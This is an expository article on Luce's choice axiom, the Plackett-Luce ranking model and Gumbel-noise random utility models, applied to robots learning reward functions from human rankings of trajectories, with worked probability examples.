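# Luce's choice axiom as a model of how people rank robot trajectories

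## Why a robot needs a model of how people rank

Luce's choice axiom assumes that the odds of a person picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Someone who picks tea over coffee two times out of three should still pick tea twice as often as coffee when juice is also offered. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the axiom in 1959. A robot can learn what a person wants by showing them a few of its motions and asking for a ranking, and the axiom leads to a formula for how probable each ranking is. Whether people rank robot motions as the formula requires is an empirical question. If they don't, a robot that relies on the formula will draw the wrong conclusions from honest answers.

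### A banana and three shelves

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a household task in which a Fetch robot, a wheeled research robot with one arm, has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space, but cooked meals usually go there. The middle shelf is for fruit but is already full, so the robot may knock other fruit off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room, but it is used for toys. The researchers told participants that there was no correct choice.

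A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the full sequence of states the robot passes through and actions it takes during one such motion. Myers and colleagues produced 351 trajectories by combining three shelves, three speeds, three points where the gripper holds the banana, and thirteen spots on the shelf where the banana ends up. They filmed a short clip of the real robot performing each one.

A *feature* is a number that summarises one aspect of a trajectory. The banana trajectories have thirteen features, listed together as Φ(ξ). Three mark the shelf, one records whether the robot avoided dropping anything, and the other nine come from the speed, grip and placement.

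A *reward function* R gives each trajectory a number, higher for what the person prefers. Myers and colleagues use a weighted sum, R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's features and ω holds one weight per feature. Someone who hates seeing fruit on the floor has a large positive weight on the nothing-dropped feature. The weights can also describe a preference for a medium speed, because the features include both speed y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and y(1 − y), which peaks at one half. If y were the only speed feature, the best speed would always be the fastest or the slowest. A weighted sum cannot describe a concern that no feature measures, such as the noise of the motors.

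The robot has the features of every trajectory but not the person's weights, which it must infer from the person's answers. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. In a *ranking query*, the person sees K trajectories and orders them from best to worst. Myers and colleagues showed participants six clips at a time and had them click on the clips in order from most to least preferred.

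Suppose a query has only three clips, one per shelf, and the robot drops some fruit in the middle-shelf clip. One person ranks them top, bottom, middle, because a banana belongs near other food. Another ranks them bottom, top, middle, because the meals shelf should hold only meals. Both put the middle clip last because they dislike the mess, and they differ only in how they order the other two. From these two short lists, the robot has to estimate thirteen weights for each person.

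### Why ask for a ranking

Roboticists first tried other ways to get a reward function. Writing one by hand is a slow, failure-prone process of trial and error, according to a 2019 Stanford AI Lab post, and it gets harder as tasks grow more complex. A person could score each trajectory instead, but *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people find it difficult to say how much numerical reward a trajectory should get. A person could also push the arm back on course whenever it errs, but *APReL* (2021), which introduces a software library for active preference-based learning, warns that physical corrections can be unsafe.

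The most popular alternative is demonstration. A person steers the robot through the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be close to optimal (inverse reinforcement learning). This can work very well when the demonstrations are good, but they often aren't on a many-jointed arm, because it has more joints than a joystick has directions. The Stanford AI Lab asked people to steer an arm around an obstacle to a black pad. Even a participant with long experience of controlling robots approached jerkily and stopped short of the pad. Another participant said, "I had a hard time controlling the robot."

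Better controllers would solve only part of this problem. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) collects cases in which people can operate the machine well but still demonstrate something other than what they want. For example, research it cites suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, so a car that learned only from its owner's driving would be too bold.

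Comparing clips takes much less skill than giving a demonstration, because a person can see which of two attempts went better without being able to move the arm. The Stanford AI Lab had 15 people each train a robot in two ways, once from demonstrations alone and once with DemPref, which starts from demonstrations and then has the person compare trajectories. Participants overwhelmingly rated the DemPref robot as better at the task. Since DemPref also uses demonstrations, the study supports adding comparisons but provides little evidence about dropping demonstrations altogether. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each query, and one person found it tricky to work out the purpose of a given comparison.

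A pairwise comparison is easy to answer but provides little information. Its answer carries at most one bit, whereas a demonstration contains an action for every time step. Ranking more trajectories can provide more information than a pairwise comparison. Picking the best of six clips has six possible outcomes, or at most about 2.6 bits, while ordering all six has 720, or at most about 9.5 bits. An answer reaches these maximums only if every outcome was equally probable beforehand. For the same reason, the Stanford group had people rank three trajectories rather than pick a favourite, which would have left out their opinion of the other two. However, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings put a greater burden on the people who provide them.

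Myers and colleagues also preferred rankings because rankings can reveal differences between people whose answers are pooled. Suppose two people with exactly opposite tastes in shelves each supply half the answers anonymously. Every pairwise comparison will split evenly, as it would for one indifferent person. If they rank three clips in full, only two orders will appear, whereas an indifferent person would produce all six. For less extreme tastes, the robot needs longer rankings. The mathematical guarantee that Myers and colleagues rely on for telling two reward functions apart requires at least six trajectories per query and assumes that both people rank according to the formula.

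### Why a ranking does not settle the reward

People contradict themselves fairly often when they rank trajectories, so the robot needs a model that assigns probabilities to their answers. If people always ranked strictly by reward, the robot could eliminate every reward function that disagreed with an answer and keep the rest.

The best figures on how consistently people compare robot motions come from *FARPLS* (2024), a study of software for labelling trajectories. Its 42 participants each judged 115 pairs of clips of a robot picking up and placing objects, and ten of those pairs were repeats of earlier ones. The 21 people who saw only the two videos side by side gave the same answer on 79% of the repeats, compared with 89% for the 21 who also saw features and key frames. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because the second system also chose which pairs to show and prompted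 inconsistent users to take a break. Both groups were fairly confident in their labels, and their confidence did not differ significantly, so people seem to be poor judges of their own consistency.

The repeat rate gives an estimate of the error rate. If a person picks the better clip with probability p each time, independently, two answers about the same pair agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 79% then implies a p of about 0.88, and agreement of 89% a p of about 0.94. With the plain interface, roughly one answer in eight therefore favors the worse clip. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it treats all pairs as equally hard, which they surely aren't.

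People seem less consistent on other tasks. *InterSocialBench* (2026) uses written scenarios about what a companion robot should do next, and on its repeated items participants' top choices matched 43 times and differed 56 times. According to the paper, a single repeat per person cannot separate inattention from a preference that shifts with context. These are very different problems for a robot learning someone's wishes, but most models treat both as noise.

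Under the strict rule, a person who prefers the top-shelf clip on Monday and the bottom-shelf clip on Tuesday eliminates every reward function except those that score the two clips equally. A *response model*, which is a formula for the probability of each possible answer given a reward function, avoids this problem. Once the person has answered, the robot can use the formula to calculate how probable that answer was under each candidate reward function. Statisticians call the formula the *likelihood* when the answer is fixed and the reward function varies.

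Suppose a robot is considering two candidates. Under the first, the top shelf has a higher reward than the bottom shelf, and under the second, the reverse is true. Before the person answers, the robot gives each candidate a probability of 0.5, called the *prior*. The person then compares the two clips and picks the top shelf. If people pick the option with the higher reward 88% of the time, the likelihood of this answer is 0.88 under the first candidate and 0.12 under the second. The robot multiplies each likelihood by its prior and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior*, the robot's updated probabilities, which here are 0.88 and 0.12. A second answer in favor of the top shelf raises the first candidate's probability to 0.98, but one in favor of the bottom shelf returns both probabilities to 0.5.

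If people instead pick the better option only 60% of the time, two votes for the top shelf leave the first candidate at 0.69. The person made the same choices in both cases, so the robot's drop from near certainty to mild suspicion comes entirely from the response model. A robot that overestimates people's reliability will commit to a reward function too early, while one that underestimates it will keep asking questions whose answers it already has.

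With real weights there are infinitely many candidates, but the arithmetic is the same:

P(ω | answers) ∝ P(ω) × P(answer 1 | ω) × P(answer 2 | ω) × …

For the prior P(ω), Myers and colleagues use a bell curve centered on zero for each weight, so that before any answers, a person is as likely to like a feature as to dislike it. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if each answer depends solely on the current query and the person's weights. *FARPLS* gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Its participants got faster over time, which the paper attributes to growing familiarity with the task and with their own criteria for comparison. People who are still working out what they care about during the first few clips may not yet have a fixed ω.

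A flat 88% is too simple to use in practice. It implies the same error rate when two clips are nearly identical as when one shows a clean placement and the other shows fruit falling everywhere. It also covers only pairs, while a query with six clips has 720 possible answers, each of which needs a probability. Luce's axiom, together with a rule for converting rewards into odds, solves both problems using only one reward number per trajectory, which is much of its appeal.

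### From paired comparisons to robot trajectories

The formula is much older than its use in robotics. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons in which every item has a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. In his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, Luce derived the same rule from his axiom for choices from sets of any size. Robin Plackett extended it to complete orderings in 1975 by treating a ranking as a series of first choices, hence the name Plackett-Luce model. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues extended learning from pairwise comparisons to continuous robot trajectories. They tested it in simulated driving, using an algorithm that decides which two trajectories to show next. Myers and colleagues moved on to rankings in 2021 with the Plackett-Luce model, which they chose because it naturally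 extends the model that roboticists had already used successfully for picking the best of several options. That is a reasonable engineering reason, but it isn't evidence that people rank this way, and the same paper mentions another family, the Mallows models, that researchers also use for rankings. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) still uses Plackett-Luce to learn users' reward functions from rankings of robot behaviours, and *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) treats it as one well-studied member of a broader class of models of noisy human preference.

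Several kinds of evidence bear on the model. Mathematical arguments can show what kind of random error would make a person's choices obey the axiom, but not whether people make errors of that kind. The most direct test of the axiom is a laboratory experiment in which researchers add or remove an option and check whether the odds between the others change, though the options are usually not robot motions. Surveys in which people rank many items can test Plackett's extra assumption that a ranking is a series of first choices. Robot experiments can show whether using the formula helps a robot predict a person's rankings, but when the rankings come from a simulation that itself follows the formula, the experiments test only the algorithm, not how people rank. Studies of what people attend to when they compare trajectories can show whether a single reward number is the right input to the formula.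 Reward models, the networks that developers train on large collections of human preferences, can show how well the formula predicts choices at a far larger scale than any robot study has reached.

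## From the axiom to the probability of a ranking

The formula that robots apply to rankings combines three assumptions. The first, Luce's choice axiom, restricts how a person's choices change when the set of options changes. The second, the ranking postulate, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The third is that an exponential function turns rewards into odds. The axiom could be true of a person even if either of the other two assumptions were false, so Myers and colleagues are using shorthand when they describe the whole procedure as an iterative process that uses Luce's choice axiom.

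### Two forms of the axiom

Take three clips of the banana robot. In clip A the banana ends up on the top shelf, in clip B on the bottom shelf, and in clip C on the middle shelf, with some fruit on the floor. Suppose a person who sees all three picks A as the best 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. She picks A twice as often as B, and under the axiom this ratio has to stay at two to one in every set that contains both clips. Writing P(x, S) for the probability that she picks x from the set S, the constant-odds form of the axiom is

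P(x, S) / P(y, S) = P(x, T) / P(y, T)

for all sets S and T that contain both x and y. If the robot shows only A and B, she should therefore pick A two times in three. This constant-odds property is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. (Voting theorists use the same name for a different condition, about whether an extra candidate can change who wins an election.)

The nested-subset form compares a set with a smaller set inside it. If S is part of T, then

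P(x, T) = P(S, T) × P(x, S)

where P(S, T) is the probability that the pick from T is one of the options in S. In the example, her pick from all three clips is A or B 90% of the time, and 0.6 = 0.9 × 2/3. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) describes a choice from a subset as a choice from the full set, conditioned on that choice being in the subset. So the robot could learn how often she prefers A to B without ever showing the two alone. It could show all three clips many times, throw away the answers in which she picked C, and count the rest. When C disappears, its 10% goes to A and B in proportion to what they already had: A gains 6.7 points and B gains 3.3.

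The two forms are equivalent as long as no probability is zero. Dividing the nested equation for x by the one for y cancels P(S, T), so the odds in S match the odds in T. If neither of two sets contains the other, the odds in each match the odds in their union, so they match each other. Conversely, constant odds mean that P(y, S) / P(x, S) = P(y, T) / P(x, T) for every y in S. Summing these equations over all y in S gives 1 / P(x, S) = P(S, T) / P(x, T), which is the nested form rearranged. Lambrecht (2020), in *Independence of Alternatives in ranking models*, notes that Luce proved only the first direction, and credits the full equivalence to a 2019 paper by Breitmoser.

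The axiom concerns one person with fixed tastes. A pool of people can break it even if every member obeys it. Suppose half of a robot's users prefer A to B by four to one, and the other half prefer B to A by four to one, so the pool splits evenly. The robot then adds a clip that the second half nearly always pick. Most of the votes for A or B now come from the first half, so A leads B by almost four to one. Myers and colleagues, who pool anonymous answers, avoid this problem by applying the formula to each reward function separately and averaging the results, weighting each by its share of the answers.

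### One value per option

If the axiom holds, one number per option is enough to describe a person's choices from every possible set. Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, identifies this result as Theorem 3 of Luce's 1959 book. It assumes that no choice probability is 0 or 1 in any set of two or more options. Each option x then has a positive value v(x) such that

P(x, S) = v(x) / (sum of the values of all options in S)

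To prove it, pick any option r as a reference and set v(r) = 1. For every other option x, let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over r when they are the only two options, P(x, {x, r}) / P(r, {x, r}). These odds are positive and finite because neither probability is zero.

Let x and y be any two options in a set S. If r is not in S, adding it leaves the odds between x and y unchanged, by the axiom. With r in the set, the odds of x against r are v(x) and the odds of y against r are v(y), so the odds of x against y are v(x) / v(y). The choice probabilities in S are therefore proportional to the values, and since they add up to one, each equals the option's value divided by the sum of the values in S.

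The values are unique up to a common factor. If another set of values w reproduces the same choices, then w(x) / w(r) also equals the odds of x against r, which are v(x), so w(x) = w(r) × v(x) for every x. In the example, the values 6, 3 and 1 work for A, B and C, and so do 60, 30 and 10.

This strongly restricts how people may choose. Odds have to multiply along a chain, so someone who picks A over B at odds of three to one, and B over C at three to one, must pick A over C at nine to one. The theorem also reduces how much a robot has to learn. Six clips form 57 different sets of two or more. *On L-decomposability of random orderings* (Csiszár, 2009) gives a formula by which an unrestricted description of someone's choices from all these sets takes 129 numbers. Under the axiom it takes five, because each clip has one value and multiplying all six values by the same positive number leaves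 the choice probabilities unchanged.

The proof fails if the person never picks C when A is available, because the odds of A against C are then infinite. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) worked out what the axiom implies when probabilities can be zero. The person chooses as if she first kept only the options that were best under some fixed preference, and then picked at random among those tied options. Values can describe only the second step. Horan notes that real choice data almost always include options that people never choose. The formula used in robotics gives every clip a positive probability, so even the one with fruit all over the floor has some small chance of coming first.

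### From values to rewards

Luce's theorem provides values for the clips but no link between those values and the reward function R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ) that the robot wants to learn. Roboticists add the link themselves by assuming that v(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)), which gives

P(ξ, S) = exp(R(ξ)) / (sum of exp(R) over all trajectories in S)

This is the *Luce-Shepard rule*, which economists call multinomial logit and neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers call softmax. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* points out that anyone who fits a logistic regression to choice data implicitly assumes that people turn utilities into choices this way.

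Setting v = exp(R) is a real assumption only when the reward R is restricted to a particular form, such as a weighted sum of features. Otherwise, one could define R as the logarithm of any positive v. Setting v = R would also satisfy the axiom when rewards are positive, but it would lead to different predictions. Under the exponential, the odds of x against y are exp(R(x) − R(y)), which depend only on the difference between the rewards. A one-point lead gives odds of 2.72 to one whether the rewards are 2 and 1 or 11 and 10. With v = R, the odds would be two to one in the first case and 1.1 to one in the second.

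The exponential is practical because a value must be positive, and exp(R) is positive even when R is a weighted sum that comes out negative. This doesn't show that people's odds depend on reward differences, though some theories about the noise in people's judgments do lead to the exponential.

The exponential also gives the reward scale a fixed unit. Doubling every reward makes the predicted rankings more consistent, because a one-point lead becomes a two-point lead. Many papers therefore write exp(β·R), where the *rationality coefficient* β sets how consistent the person is. The examples below use β = 1.

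### The ranking postulate

The axiom covers only first choices, and Lambrecht gives an example of how little it restricts the rest of a ranking. Someone comparing clips A, B and C picks A over either of the others two times in three and is evenly split between B and C. When offered all three, she picks A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The odds between any two clips are the same with or without the third, so she obeys the axiom. But suppose she ranks the clips in only three orders: A, B, C half the time, and B, A, C and C, A, B a quarter of the time each. A is then above B in 75% of her rankings, although she picks A over B only 67% of the time when they are alone. She also puts B ahead of C whenever A comes first, although she has no preference between B and C when they are alone.

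Luce's *ranking postulate* rules out this kind of behaviour. It treats the top clip as the person's choice from the full set, the second as her choice from the clips that remain, and so on. At each step she chooses with the same probabilities as if she had been offered only the remaining clips. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) calls this a sequence of independent choices. Her next choice may depend on which clips are left, but not on the order in which she ranked the earlier ones.

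A person could also satisfy the postulate and violate the axiom, as in the Mallows model, the other family of ranking models that Myers and colleagues considered. In this model, a ranking's probability falls exponentially with the number of pairs it reverses from a reference order. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains how repeated first choices can produce the same rankings. At each step, an option's weight shrinks by a fixed factor for every remaining option above it in the reference order. Suppose the reference order is A, B, C and the factor is one half. If only A and C are on offer, their weights are 1 and 1/2, so the odds of choosing A over C are two to one. Adding B lowers C's weight to 1/4 and doubles those odds to four to one, which the axiom forbids.

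On its own, the postulate is a weak assumption. Csiszár's results imply that with three clips it excludes nothing, so any probabilities for the six possible orders are compatible with some series of first choices. This is because each pair of clips is left over after exactly one first pick. B and C remain only when A came first, so a modeller can set the odds between them to whatever the rankings show. Rankings of three clips therefore cannot refute the postulate by themselves. A researcher would also need the same person's choices from pairs, or longer rankings. With four clips the postulate restricts the probabilities, since it allows 17 free parameters where an unrestricted model of the 24 orders has 23. With six clips it allows 129, against 719.

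*A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* (Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, 2020) derives the same ranking model from an assumption about rankings alone, called independence from the past. When the options are split into two groups, the order within the second group is assumed to be independent of the event that the first group takes all the top places in a particular order. For instance, the robot should learn nothing about how a person ordered B and C from knowing that she put A first. If she also chooses from any smaller set by taking the option highest in her full ranking, Luce's axiom follows. This version is useful for judging whether the model is plausible. A person who puts A first because she has just decided that speed matters will probably use speed to order B and C too, and her rankings will then violate the assumption.

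### The formula and a worked example

By the ranking postulate, the probability of the order A, B, C is the probability of picking A from all three clips times the probability of picking B from the remaining two. The last clip takes the last place automatically. The axiom and the exponential then supply the two choice probabilities. For K trajectories, numbered so that ξ₁ is the one the person puts first and ξ_K the one she puts last, the same steps give

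P(ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξ_K) = the product, for i from 1 to K, of exp(R(ξᵢ)) / [exp(R(ξᵢ)) + exp(R(ξᵢ₊₁)) + … + exp(R(ξ_K))]

This is the *Plackett-Luce model*. Each fraction is one application of Luce's rule, and the denominator loses a term each time the person places a clip. The final fraction is always 1. The basic model does not allow ties, so a person who finds two clips equally good still has to rank one above the other. *Modelling rankings in R* describes software that fits an extension of the model that allows ties.

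Suppose now that the three clips have rewards A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. Their values are exp(2) = 7.389, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(0) = 1, with a total of 11.107. The person picks A first with probability 7.389 / 11.107 = 0.665. If she does, B and C remain, and she picks B with probability 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The other five orders work in the same way:

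| Order, best to worst | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

The six probabilities add up to one. The two orders that begin with A share the factor 0.665, and their other factors, 0.731 and 0.269, sum to one, so their probabilities add up to 0.665. In the same way, the probabilities of the orders that begin with B add up to 0.245, and those of the orders that begin with C add up to 0.090. *Choosing to Rank* proves that the total is one for any number of options and any rule for the single choices, so the robot does not have to sum over all 720 orders of six clips to normalise the formula.

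The most probable order always sorts the clips by reward. Here that order has a probability of 0.486, so someone whose rankings follow the model exactly returns a different order slightly more than half the time.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the probabilities. If the rewards rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 12, 11 and 10, every value becomes exp(10) times larger, and this factor cancels in each fraction. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes the equivalent property that multiplying every value by the same positive constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. A robot therefore cannot learn from rankings whether the person finds even the best clip acceptable. Three excellent placements and three terrible ones produce the same probabilities if the gaps between their rewards are the same. Likewise, if all the clips in a query move at the same speed, the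 speed weights add the same amount to every reward, so the person's ranking carries no information about those weights. Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. For example, doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of the ranking A, B, C from 0.486 to 0.763.

The example also shows that the ranking model agrees with the Bradley-Terry model on pairwise comparisons. A is above B in three of the six orders, and their probabilities add up to 0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066 = 0.731. If the robot showed only A and B, the Bradley-Terry model would give A a probability of 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), which is also 0.731. This agreement holds for any number of clips. As the person works down the list, she picks from sets that contain both A and B until she picks one of the two. By the constant-odds property, the odds between them are the same at every step, so it makes no difference how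 many other clips she places first. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the general version, in which the order of any subset within a longer ranking follows the Plackett-Luce formula with the same values. A robot can therefore fit a single reward function to answers from queries of different sizes.

Treating a ranking of three clips as three separate pairwise comparisons would still be wrong. Multiplying the probabilities that A beats B, that B beats C and that A beats C gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, not 0.486. The results differ because three independent comparisons can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking cannot. In this example they would do so about 13% of the time.

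### Picking the best first or the worst first

A person could also build a ranking from the bottom by rejecting the worst clip, then the worst of those that remain, and so on. It seems natural to expect each ranking to have the same probability either way. In *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, Yellott (1980) gives the example of three tones, where one would expect a given loudness order to be equally probable whether the instruction is to rank them from loudest to softest or from softest to loudest.

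Under Luce's rule, the probability of a ranking of three clips depends on whether the person picks the best clip first or rejects the worst first. When she starts from the bottom, the probability that she rejects a clip as the worst is proportional to exp(−R). For a pair, the two procedures agree, because she rejects B in favour of A with probability 0.731, which is also the probability that she picks A. For three clips, they differ. To rank the clips A, C, B from the bottom, she first rejects B from all three, with probability 0.245, and then rejects C in favour of A, with probability 0.881. The product is 0.216, compared with 0.179 when she picks the best first.

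| Order, best to worst | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Luce found this incompatibility in 1959, and Block and Marschak extended his result in 1960. Their theorem, as Yellott presents it, starts from three conditions. First, the probability of picking an option equals the probability of ranking it ahead of everything else on offer. Second, a ranking is a series of independent choices, whether the person starts from the best or the worst. Third, a given order is equally probable from either starting point. If all three conditions hold, the person must be indifferent between the options. With three clips, she would pick each one a third of the time and give each of the six orders with probability 1/6. *Choosing to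 Rank* states that, under Luce's rule with three or more options, best-first and worst-first ranking agree only if every order is equally probable.

The proof for three options is short. Agreement on pairs requires that a clip's value for being picked as the worst be 1/v, up to a common factor. Agreement on the order x, y, z then requires

v(x) / [v(x) + v(y) + v(z)] × v(y) / [v(y) + v(z)] = (1/v(z)) / [1/v(x) + 1/v(y) + 1/v(z)] × (1/v(y)) / [1/v(x) + 1/v(y)]

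Multiplying out and cancelling leaves v(y)² = v(x) × v(z), so the middle clip's reward must be exactly halfway between the other two. B's reward is halfway in the example, so A, B, C and C, B, A each have the same probability in both columns. For the other orders to agree as well, A's reward would have to be halfway between those of B and C, and C's halfway between those of A and B. All these conditions can hold only if the three rewards are equal.

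The direction of ranking also affects whether choices of the best item satisfy the axiom. Lambrecht illustrates this with an urn of coloured balls. If the first colour drawn takes first place, the odds between blue and red depend only on the numbers of blue and red balls, so adding black balls does not change them. If the first colour drawn takes last place, adding black balls changes the odds that blue rather than red finishes first. The same happens when a person ranks the clips by eliminating the worst. Her rejections satisfy Luce's axiom, but her choices of the best clip violate it. She puts A at the top with probability 0.702 and C with probability 0.053, so the odds between them are about 13 to one, but they fall to 7.4 to one when B is left out of the query.

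Yellott's computer search found that with three options, the two procedures never differ by more than 0.05 in the probability of any order, and he concluded that an experiment could hardly detect the difference. That is reassuring for queries of three clips, but small differences can add up across the many orders of a longer list. Suppose one of six clips has a value of 5 and the other five have a value of 1. A person who picks the best first puts the good clip at the top with probability 5/10 = 0.50. A person who eliminates the worst first puts it there only if it survives five rounds, with probability 5/5.2 × 4/4.2 × 3/3.2 × 2/2.2 × 1/1.2 = 0.65. Yet the two people would answer every pairwise comparison in the same way. A robot that used only first places and modeled the second person as picking the best first would estimate the good clip's value at about 9.3 instead of 5.

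The participants who ranked banana clips for Myers and colleagues clicked on their favourite first, as the best-first model assumes. But the interface controlled only the order of the clicks. A participant may well have spotted the clip with fruit on the floor and mentally put it last before choosing a favourite. This would not matter under the Mallows model, which gives a ranking the same probability when both the ranking and the reference order are reversed, but using that model would mean giving up constant odds.

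## Why a noisy reward maximiser would obey the axiom

Besides being convenient, the exponential link between rewards and odds can be derived in two ways. If a person judges each clip with a random error from a particular distribution and then sorts the clips by how good they seem, her rankings follow the Plackett-Luce formula exactly. Information theory gives the same exponential without a model of how she decides. Both derivations are mathematically sound, but their assumptions about people are open to doubt.

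### Adding noise and sorting

A *random utility model* assumes that a person always chooses the option that seems best at that moment, but that how good an option seems can vary from one occasion to the next. The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone used it in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* to explain why an observer who compares the same two things repeatedly gives different answers.

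Let Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Gᵢ be how good robot clip i seems, where Rᵢ is its reward and Gᵢ is the error. Suppose the errors are independent and all follow the *Gumbel distribution*, under which an error is at most x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). This distribution has a standard deviation of 1.28, and large overestimates are more common than large underestimates. Its mean of 0.58 doesn't affect the ranking because it makes every clip seem better by the same amount.

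Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that this person obeys Luce's rule and credits the result to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, so Gᵢ = −log Yᵢ, where Yᵢ exceeds y with probability exp(−y). If we write the reward as Rᵢ = log vᵢ, then Uᵢ = log(vᵢ / Yᵢ). The person chooses the clip with the largest Uᵢ, which is the one with the smallest Tᵢ = Yᵢ / vᵢ. Tᵢ is also an exponential waiting time. It exceeds t with probability exp(−vᵢt), so it tends to be shorter for better clips.

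Clip i comes first at time t if its own clock rings then, which has density vᵢ exp(−vᵢt), while every other clock is still silent, which has probability exp(−vⱼt) for each other clip j. Multiplying these terms and adding up over all times gives

P(i first) = ∫ vᵢ exp(−(v₁ + … + v_K)t) dt = vᵢ / (v₁ + … + v_K)

with t running from zero to infinity. This is Luce's rule, and since Rᵢ = log vᵢ, each value is exp(Rᵢ).

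The rest of the ranking is the order in which the other clocks ring. Exponential waiting times are memoryless. If a clock has not rung by time t, the probability that it stays silent for a further s is exp(−v(t + s)) / exp(−vt) = exp(−vs), the same as at the start. After the first clock rings, the others therefore behave as if they had just been started. Clip j's clock rings next with probability vⱼ divided by the sum of the remaining values, whichever clip came first and however long it took. Repeating this for each later position gives the full Plackett-Luce formula. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) lists this memoryless property among the main merits of Gumbel noise.

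Programmers use the result to simulate rankings. *PLR* (2026), which looks for good orderings of the examples in a language model's prompt, draws a number u between 0 and 1 for each item, adds −log(−log u) to the item's score and sorts the items by the total. Suppose clips A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the draws are 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. The errors are then −0.19, 1.03 and 0.37, so the simulated person perceives rewards of 1.81, 2.03 and 0.37 and ranks the clips B, A, C. Over many draws, that order comes up 21.6% of the time, which is the probability the formula gives.

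With three clips, sorting also makes the ranking postulate follow from the axiom. In any random utility model, B is above C either because B came first or because the order was A, B, C. The probability of A, B, C is therefore P(B above C) − P(B first), here 0.731 − 0.245 = 0.486. First-choice probabilities thus determine the ranking probabilities. With four clips, the postulate may not follow from the axiom. In his 1980 paper, Yellott constructs a random utility model in which a person picks evenly from every set, as the axiom allows, but can produce only half of the 24 possible orders, because the order of her top two clips determines the order of her bottom two. He also proves that if the errors have the same joint distribution whatever the rewards are, any random utility model that always matches Luce's rule for first choices also matches Plackett-Luce for rankings.

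### How special Gumbel noise is

For pairwise comparisons, other kinds of noise besides Gumbel also give Luce's choice probabilities. The difference between the two errors only has to follow a logistic distribution, which is true of Gumbel errors and of Gumbel errors with the sign reversed. Yellott cites a third solution, published by Laha in 1964, whose formula takes up at least a page, and says nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

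Yellott proved that if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for each of three or more options, only Gumbel noise, with any mean and spread, produces Luce's rule. The theorem explains why ranking from the best and ranking from the worst disagree under Luce's rule. Rejecting the clip with the smallest U is the same as choosing the one with the largest −U, which reverses the sign of both the rewards and the errors. Reversed Gumbel errors still produce Luce's rule for two clips but not for three. In the example, a person who sorts noisy values puts C last 70% of the time, while one who rejects by Luce's rule does so 67% of the time.

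Yellott also looked for a plausible condition on behaviour that would have led Thurstone to Gumbel noise. If someone is choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, her probability of taking coffee should arguably stay the same if she is instead offered k identical servings of each, for any k. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The best of k Gumbel draws is again a Gumbel draw, shifted up by log k, so all three drinks gain equally. With normal errors, the best of k draws varies less as k grows, so the drink with the highest reward is chosen increasingly often.

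The argument for Gumbel noise has a weak point, which is its assumption that each identical cup gets its own independent error. A person who overestimates one cup of coffee will presumably overestimate an identical one by the same amount. If identical cups share an error, adding more of them changes nothing under any kind of noise, so the argument no longer supports Gumbel noise in particular.

### Thurstone's normal errors

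Thurstone used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is the natural choice if an error is the sum of many small influences. A Gumbel error, by contrast, could arise if a person judged each clip by the most favourable of many fleeting impressions. Thurstone defined his psychological scale so that the errors would be normal on it, without claiming to have observed a bell curve in anyone's mind, and he suggested that researchers try other shapes. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, report that critics attacked his models for resting on an apparently untestable assumption of normality.

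In practice the two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart. If normal errors have the same standard deviation as the Gumbel errors above, the probability of picking the better of two clips is as follows:

| Reward gap | Gumbel errors | Normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.986 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.9995 |

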